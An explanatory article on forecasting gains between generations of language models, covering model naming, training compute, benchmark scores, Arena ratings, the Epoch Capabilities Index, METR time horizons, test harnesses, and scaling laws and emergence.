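# How much better the next generation of language models will be: expectations, methods and track record

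## What is a new generation of language model?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and works out what text should follow. The chatbot ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, runs on language models, as do Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers replace their models every few weeks or months, and they usually mark what they regard as a major step with a new whole number, as in GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models that share a whole number make up a generation. The term has no technical definition beyond that, and developers can apply it to any model they choose.

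Long before a new generation of language model comes out, its developer, future users, investors and professional forecasters guess how much better it will be than the last one. Their guesses are easier to understand if you know how developers build a model and where in the process they can make it better.

### How developers build and run a model

Models handle text in short chunks called tokens. "Cat" is probably one token, while "hippopotamus" may be several. Developers charge by the token. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* prices GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's top model as of November 2026, at $40 per million tokens it writes.

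Pretraining comes first. The developer has the model predict each next token in a huge body of text and adjusts the model slightly after every error. A person who read ten thousand recipes with one word covered at a time would learn that "preheat the" is followed by "oven", and would also learn a good deal about cooking.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained may respond to "How do I get wine out of a carpet?" with five more household questions, because web pages often list such questions together. Developers then train it on worked examples and people's ratings of its replies until it answers the question.

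One kind of post-training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with a known result or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to a right answer, without checking the steps in between.

Inference compute is the computation that a model uses to answer, after training. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 will usually do better by working it out on paper than by guessing, and reasoning models similarly write out a long chain of intermediate steps. Customers can often choose how much inference compute to buy. In a roundup of November 2026 releases, TecAdmin (2026) lists five effort settings for GPT-6.2 Astra, from "low" to "max", so one model under one name performs at several levels.

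Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication, and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a standard laptop would take 30 million years to perform 10^27 FLOP.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

The laptop would need about 30 years to do the computation used to train GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019 and Transformer puts at 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that GPT-3, which followed in May 2020, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, or some 9,000 years on the laptop. It puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 600,000 years. These are outside estimates, and OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4.

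Training compute grew about 300-fold in the first step and closer to 70-fold in the second. Still, Epoch AI's later article *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) fairly summarizes the history as around a hundredfold more compute for each whole-number version.

Users saw what the models could do rather than the compute behind them. GPT-3 startled the technology industry, and GPT-4 had no rival for most of a year. Size, ability and version number had all gone up together, so the public reasonably took a higher number as a sign of a larger and more capable model. OpenAI encouraged this. Romero (2024), in *GPT-5*, a long essay on the then-unreleased model, cites a March 2024 podcast interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he expected the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to equal the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

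Epoch AI found that the compute used to train the largest models grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year up to May 2024. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about three years, close to the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that a hundredfold increase every two years would need ten times more capacity each year, which he thought unrealistic, but that one every three years might be feasible.

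### How the numbers came loose

After GPT-4, OpenAI stopped naming its models in a single sequence. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, under a new line of names. GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model that many found disappointing, followed in February 2025, and o3, another reasoning model, in April 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If so, OpenAI decided late on that it was not good enough to be called GPT-5 and used the name for a different model.

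Romero had described this possibility ten months earlier. He argued that names such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are placeholders for a level of ability that OpenAI thinks good enough for a given number, and that nobody outside the company would notice if it swapped the two names. He also explained that a developer would hesitate over the choice because a disappointing ".5" model makes people ask why the company did not wait, while an impressive one raises expectations for the next whole number.

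Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, was the first in the series to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Another hundredfold increase would have required a run of about 10^27 FLOP, but OpenAI instead focused on post-training a smaller model. The estimate covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total was probably higher than GPT-4.5's if one includes the experiments that led up to it. There is also no agreed rule on whether a model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote training data for it, so whether a model used more compute than the last one can depend on how the compute is counted.

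After that, the version numbers rose quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, soon after an internal alarm over Google's progress. Malay Mail's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025) reports that an OpenAI executive confirmed the alarm but denied that it had sped up the release. GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 followed, according to 9to5Mac and AI News Today, a site that compiles OpenAI's announcements. In its July 2026 release notes, OpenAI (2026) introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as its "flagship reasoning model".

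GPT-6 Astra followed eight weeks later, on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page has the title "A new generation of intelligence". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that the model might be dangerously good at breaking into computer systems.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna less than three weeks after Astra. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (Franzen, 2026) describes them as mid-priced and low-priced models that are weaker than Astra and cost half as much as their predecessors or less. OpenAI had used the name "Sol" for its flagship in July but used it for a cheaper tier in September.

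GPT-6.1 Sol was released on 29 September, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, and it too ranked below GPT-6 Astra despite its higher number. OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra without releasing it because it frequently ignored instructions, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost*. GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October, and *Versjonsmerknader* (2026), the Norwegian edition of OpenAI's release notes, describes it as a "fast, efficient model". OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to 5 November, after the GPT-6.1 models despite its lower number. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol came last, on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

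| Released | Model | What it was | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | About 10^21 FLOP | Transformer |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | About 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Epoch AI |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | About 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Epoch AI |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | First reasoning model | AI News Today |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Very large pretrained model | AI News Today |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | Reasoning model | AI News Today |
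| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Less training compute than GPT-4.5 | 9to5Mac |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Update | 9to5Mac |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Update | Malay Mail |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.3 | Update | 9to5Mac |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Update | AI News Today |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Update | AI News Today |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagship | OpenAI |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Flagship | Axios |
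| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Cheaper tiers | Franzen |
| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Cheaper tier | endoflife.date |
| 26 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Fast, efficient model | OpenAI |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Specialist model | OpenAI |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Flagship and cheaper tier | TecAdmin |

OpenAI also uses the word "generation" loosely. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, it said it generally retires models "two generations back". GPT-5.6 is one whole number behind GPT-6.2, so it is two generations back only if a decimal release can count as a generation.

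Other developers number their models in their own ways. Anthropic released the top model of its fifth generation under two names, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* explains that they are the same model, and that Fable is the version for general use, with limits on what users can do. A later version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026 as Anthropic's most capable model for technical work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists it at $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than the $50 for Fable 5.1. Google's "Gemini 4" is four models, which TecAdmin dates between 13 October and 18 November. They range from Carbon, for the hardest reasoning, to Hydrogen, the fast everyday model that replaces Google's older Flash line.

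A count of releases is therefore a poor guide to progress. Sullivan (2026), writing in *Fast Company* in September, calculated that Anthropic had released a leading model every 46 days in the first half of the year and every 26 days since, while OpenAI's interval had gone from 46 days to 51. The time between wholly new flagships had hardly changed at either company. Many of the extra releases were cheaper or more specialised versions of an existing flagship. Conversely, Sullivan treats Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, as an entirely new flagship, though its number suggests a minor update. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told him that developers time releases to hold market share, secure business customers and shape investors' expectations.

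### Three questions under one name

"How much better will the next generation be?" can mean any of these:

1. How much better will the next named model be than the one before it?
2. How much better will the best available model be on a given date?
3. How much improvement does a given rise in compute buy?

A forecast about the next named model depends on a naming decision the developer has not yet made and on the older model used for comparison. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4 but less than four months after o3. GPT-6 Astra came almost 13 months after GPT-5 but eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. Two people can correctly give different answers about how large an improvement a release is if one compares it with the previous whole-number version and the other with the best model from the month before.

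A forecast about the best model available on a given date does not depend on model names. A forecast for December 2027 can be right or wrong even if GPT-7 never appears, because the leader could be GPT-6.9 or another company's model. This kind of forecast is usually more useful to a school or employer making plans. But the forecaster has to define "available". GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.2, only to organisations it has verified.

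The effect of compute is a narrower, technical question about how much models change when they are trained with more computation but the same method. Answering it is not enough to forecast the best model, because the largest model and the best one are often different. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. Bigger runs alone therefore cannot explain how much the leading models improved. A person could expect an enormous gain from a hundredfold increase in compute, and expect the best model of late 2027 to be far ahead of today's, but still expect very little from a GPT-6.3.

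## How can the size of an improvement be measured?

People comparing the same models can disagree about the size of the improvement if they measure it in different units. Forecasts of new models mostly use four units: percentage scores, ratings from public votes, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon.

### Percentage scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. The simplest way to compare two models is to subtract one score from the other. By that method, a rise from 50% to 55% is the same size as a rise from 90% to 95%.

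On a test of 100 questions, a rise from 50% to 55% reduces the number of wrong answers by a tenth, from 50 to 45, while a rise from 90% to 95% halves it, from ten to five. Either rise saves five corrections for someone who fixes every wrong answer by hand. But many jobs require a series of steps to all go right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish ten steps without a mistake about 35% of the time, compared with 60% if it gets each step right 95% of the time. Going from 50% to 55% per step hardly helps, because the model will still fail a ten-step job more than 99 times in 100.

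According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, GPT-5.5 solved about 75% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Claude Fable 5 solved 88%. This 13-point gain removed about half of the errors. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, scores 5% on the same tier, so a 13-point gain over it would remove only about a seventh of its errors.

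The share of errors removed can mislead too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that some benchmarks contain mistakes, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. If the answer key is wrong on 3% of questions, a model that goes from 95% to 97% has removed two-fifths of its apparent errors but all of its real ones. Guessing also inflates low scores. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 50%.

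### Ratings from votes

Arena is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players. If *d* is the first model's rating minus the second's, the first model's expected share of the votes is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, and a lead of 400 points means winning ten votes out of eleven.

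IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, published Arena's ratings for the week of 9 to 15 November 2026. Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1526. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February and is nine months older, was sixth with 1503. Under the formula, this 23-point gap means that voters would prefer Gemini's answer to Claude's in about 53% of comparisons. Allowing for the margins of error in both ratings, the true figure is probably between 52% and 55%.

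A 53% win rate could mean that Gemini's answers are very slightly better at everything, or that the two models are equally good on nine requests in ten and Gemini wins five times in six on the rest. These are very different improvements, but they produce the same rating. People who ask for a birthday message or a definition may have little use for a more capable model, so their votes will split almost evenly however capable it is.

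Arena can also rank models differently from tests of ability. Opus 4.6 rated 21 points above Opus 4.8, a later version of the same model, and level with Claude Fable 5.1, though both of those models score higher than Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's index. IT之家 notes that Arena ratings reflect what users like and do not measure ability directly.

The gaps are wider on Arena's board for building web pages, where Fable 5.2 had 1838 points and Fable 5.1 had 1742. That gives the newer model a win rate of 63%, although Anthropic released the two only about ten weeks apart. Perhaps people notice a better web page more easily than a better paragraph. Each board has its own scale, so ratings are comparable only within a board.

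### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models released years apart are hard to compare directly. They have often been evaluated on different tests, and even on the same test, the old model may have scored close to zero or the new one close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses intermediate models to compare them. If models A and B were evaluated on an easy test, and models B and C on a hard one, B's results make it possible to compare A with C.

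Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, assume that three numbers determine each score:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The formula has the same form as Arena's, with a benchmark in place of the second model. Ho and colleagues compare it to chess, where puzzles have ratings as well as players.

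The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores rather than setting it in advance. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A benchmark is rated as difficult if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. It used no information about release dates or training compute.

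The units of Epoch AI's scale are arbitrary, like those of temperature. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to them. The scale has no maximum, and in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it.

The formula also helps to explain why percentage scores are hard to compare. Suppose that a benchmark has a slope of one and that a model's capability rises by one unit at a time, in the units of the formula:

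| Capability minus difficulty | Score | Percentage points gained | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 46% |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 56% |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 60% |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 62% |

Every row shows the same improvement in capability. The gain in percentage points shrinks quickly, while the share of errors removed settles at around 60%. If the formula is about right, it is therefore better to count errors when scores are high and right answers when they are low. A model that goes from 2% to 5% on a very hard benchmark has improved about as much as one that goes from 73% to 88%.

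The main weakness of the ECI is that it assumes each model has a single capability. Ho and colleagues admit that this assumption is false and chose it for simplicity. When they compared predicted scores with real ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a more recent example. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall to Fable 5.1's 164, but was three points behind it on software.

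The scores are also imprecise. In its September 2026 table, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126.2, with a 90% range from 120.8 to 130.1. Scores can also change when new results come in, even if the model hasn't changed. Claude Opus 4.5 was at 150 in that table and is at 152 on Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, which includes later results. A difference of one or two points between models therefore means little. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which raises their ECI without making them correspondingly more capable.

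### The time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

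Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is one, a model with a two-hour horizon will complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are always shorter (half an hour in this example).

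A two-hour horizon is easier to picture than an ECI of 150, but also easier to misunderstand. The two hours are how long a person takes to do the task, and the model may need only a few minutes. The model fails half of the two-hour tasks. It may do much worse at two-hour jobs in law or nursing, which METR's tasks do not represent.

METR calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. Few of its tasks take a person longer than 16 hours. Once a model can do most of the longest ones, METR has to guess the length at which the model's success rate would fall to 50%, and success or failure on one or two tasks can change the result by many hours.

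### The same steps on different yardsticks

After GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI compared the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On METR's measure, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The second improvement was smaller but took five months less, so the pace was about the same.

Epoch AI also compared scores on individual benchmarks and found dramatic gains in both steps. This is weaker evidence because Epoch AI chose well-known benchmarks on which the earlier model had struggled, which left the later model plenty of room to improve. It also had no results for the original GPT-4 on three benchmarks, so it used later versions of GPT-4 instead. It calls its estimate of the gain a loose lower bound, on the assumption that the later versions were better. But in its September index, the June 2023 version, which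 it used for two of the three benchmarks, scores about four points below the original. The ranges for the two versions overlap, so it is hard to know whether the estimated gain was too low or too high.

With the ECI, the comparison can continue past GPT-5. The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were tied at about 174 in late November 2026, according to *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026).

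| Step | Time between releases | ECI points gained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 24 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 4 months | 3 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 13 months | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 2 months | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.5 months | 8 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 15 months | 24 |

In some editions of the index, GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5 is 17 points. With either figure, the gain was smaller than GPT-5's over GPT-4 but came faster, at about 15 points a year compared with ten. By November 2026, OpenAI had improved on GPT-5 by as much as GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4, in about half the time. A third of that gain came from GPT-6.2 Astra, which is numbered as a minor update. Epoch AI's re-estimation of the scores between September and November may account for some of its eight points, but probably not most of them.

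The ECI and the time horizon clearly rise together, but converting one model's score from one measure to the other can be wrong by a factor of two. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that five extra points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would multiply the horizon by about 27, close to the actual figure of 25. But Ho and colleagues published a more precise formula for the same relationship, which gives a 48-fold increase for the same step.

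*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models, measured how far the tested models lagged behind the frontier, first with the ECI, then with Arena ratings and an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The main results had the same direction on all three scales. The audit converted between scales by matching gaps that were equally common among the papers, which made 12 ECI points equivalent to about 95 Arena points. A model 95 Arena points ahead of another would win only 63% of votes between them, so a gap that looks large on the ECI can look modest on Arena.

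OpenAI recently published a measure based on loss, the average error of a model's next-token predictions before any post-training. Parekh, who read the values off OpenAI's chart, reports that the loss hardly moved between late 2023 and 2025 and then fell about five times as much in 2026 as in the previous three years. On the ECI, by contrast, models improved a great deal in 2024 and 2025. Many of those gains probably came from post-training and from letting models reason before they answer, neither of which this kind of loss captures. Each company also measures loss on its own data, so loss cannot be used to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's.

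### When a benchmark is too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to its maximum for it to distinguish between them. A test that the strongest models almost entirely fail can become saturated in about a year. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the two strongest models that Epoch AI tracked when Anthropic released it in November 2025, and it scored 5% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Epoch AI's page lists a best score of 100% on that tier and 97% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

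Saturated tests, on which models already score near the maximum, make progress look slower than it is. Before GPT-5 came out, o3 had scored 93% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and o4-mini had scored 99% on HumanEval, a coding test. GPT-5 could therefore gain at most seven points on MMLU and one on HumanEval. Switching to a harder test solves this but can exaggerate the gain, because people tend to choose tests that the old model failed.

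Artificial Analysis changed its index twice within a week of GPT-6 Astra's release, partly for this reason. According to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report from TRT Haber, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 at first. Four days later, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated and added new tests, and Fable's lead shrank to 57 to 55. Three days after that, it added two more tests, and both models scored 53. Anyone who compared the first scores with the last would have thought both models had become much worse.

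The tied models also differed greatly in cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63, mainly because Astra wrote about a third as many tokens. Doing the same work for less than half the money is an improvement for users, but none of the four yardsticks measures it.

### The harness and other test conditions

A harness is the software around a model in a test or product, including its tools, memory and instructions. Changing it can affect performance more than moving from one generation of models to the next.

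ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out what to do. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory. OpenAI put the higher figure in its announcement and described the benchmark as saturated.

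Both scores are genuine. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since they were all tested with the same harness. The higher one is closer to what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's software. A prediction that Astra would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would have been right with one harness and far off with the other, so a forecast of a benchmark score can only be checked if it specifies the harness.

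The ECI has some of this problem too. Ho and colleagues note that many of the scores they collected from outside sources came from tests that used different harnesses for different models.

The measured size of an improvement also depends on how much inference compute the model uses. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index at its maximum effort setting, but at the next setting down it is tied with its rivals at 62.

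Evaluators also have to decide what to do when a model refuses a task. Anthropic's safeguards stop Fable 5 from answering some requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that testers could count these refusals as failures or pass the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, so part of Fable 5's score came from the older model's answers.

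A similar problem affects one of OpenAI's claims about GPT-6.2 Astra. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI said Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which another model stepped in. Depending on how one scores those nine, Fable's result could vary by about seven points, more than the gap OpenAI reported.

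Even a carefully run benchmark may not predict how useful a model will be at work. thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, and says most of the feedback on it has been negative. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

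## How much improvement does more training compute buy?

More training compute lowers a model's loss, the average error of its next-token predictions, and developers can forecast how far it will fall before they start a run. They find it much harder to forecast what the model will be able to do, such as whether spending ten times as much on the next model will make it better at programming.

### From compute to loss

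During pretraining, a model gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss on one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was 25%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and zero if it was 100%. Developers average the loss over a large sample of text that the model did not see in training.

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, text or parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) then trained more than 400 models of different sizes at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and fitted this formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

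*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^a + *B*/*D*^b

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because some words can't be predicted with certainty, such as the name that follows "My sister's name is". The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. *A* and *B* set the size of those two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The published values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

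Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter per token, so the compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That comes to 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-3. For a model of this size, the formula gives:

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

With ten times the compute, a developer could make both the model and its training text about 3.16 times larger (the square root of ten):

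1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 = 1.86

With ten times the compute, the loss fell by less than 4%. No amount of compute can bring it below 1.69, and the reducible part, which is everything above that floor, fell by about 29%, from 0.247 to 0.175.

| Compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Reducible loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 29% |
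| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 64% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same share of the remaining reducible loss, so the loss falls by less each time, first by 0.072, then by 0.051, then by 0.036. A hundredfold increase, the historical step between whole-number GPT versions, halves the reducible loss. The largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, so the lower rows extrapolate well beyond the evidence.

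The constants are also less certain than their decimal places suggest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted it badly. Its own fit gives *E* as 1.82, a as 0.35 and b as 0.37. With those constants, the tenfold increase in the worked example lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.92, which removes 34% of the reducible part.

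The correction matters more for deciding how to spend the compute. Under the original constants, spending the whole tenfold increase on more text removes 31% of the reducible loss, slightly more than splitting it evenly between a larger model and more text. This contradicted Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, which both favoured growing the model and the text together. Under the revised constants, an even split removes 34% and text alone removes 27%.

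Splitting compute badly between parameters and training tokens can waste a lot of it. DeepMind used nearly as much compute on Gopher as it later used on Chinchilla, but Gopher had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. The original formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla 67.6%.

Better methods also lower the loss without more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study from Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, two years of research lower the loss as much as an eightfold increase in compute would. The scaling law holds the method fixed, so it probably understates how much a developer's next model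 will improve on its previous one.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI tested such a forecast on GPT-4, a very expensive model. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained a series of small models with the same method, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a curve with a floor to their losses and extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's run began, without using any results from that run, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the predicted value.

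OpenAI also tried to predict an ability, namely how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from HumanEval. HumanEval has 164 short problems, and a model solves one if the program it writes passes the tests. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It tracked the logarithm of the pass rate, so even a small model that solved a problem once in a thousand attempts provided useful information.

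OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, presumably because small models almost never solved them, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report has a chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. This is impressive evidence that developers can forecast some abilities, but it comes from a single benchmark, and OpenAI chose which chart to publish.

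The report also describes a task on which the earlier trend reversed. In "hindsight neglect", someone takes a bet with bad odds and happens to win, and the model has to say whether taking the bet was a good decision. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, as if they were judging the bet by its result. GPT-4 got almost every question right, although extrapolating from the earlier results would have led to the prediction that it would do worse than GPT-3.5.

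### Why scores can jump when loss does not

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected many cases of sudden improvement. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. GPT-3 models' scores on a set of arithmetic problems stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA jumped similarly at about 10^23 FLOP.

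Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose that an answer is 20 tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model's loss on each token is *L*, its chance of a perfect answer is e^(−20*L*):

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of a perfect answer |
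|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% |

A model can improve steadily on each token while its score for fully correct answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth curves. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only when the model ranked the right option first.

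Wei responded that the strict rules are often the ones people care about. For example, a sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong. There is also some evidence that jumps can remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models of three sizes at many points in their training. On several tasks, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring rules.

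For forecasting, both sides are partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a jump in scores need not mean a jump in what the model has learned, so a forecaster who measures small improvements may be able to predict the jump in scores. But the forecaster has to find the right measurement beforehand, on models that still fail the task. OpenAI did this on HumanEval with log pass rates, a method that depended on small models occasionally succeeding.

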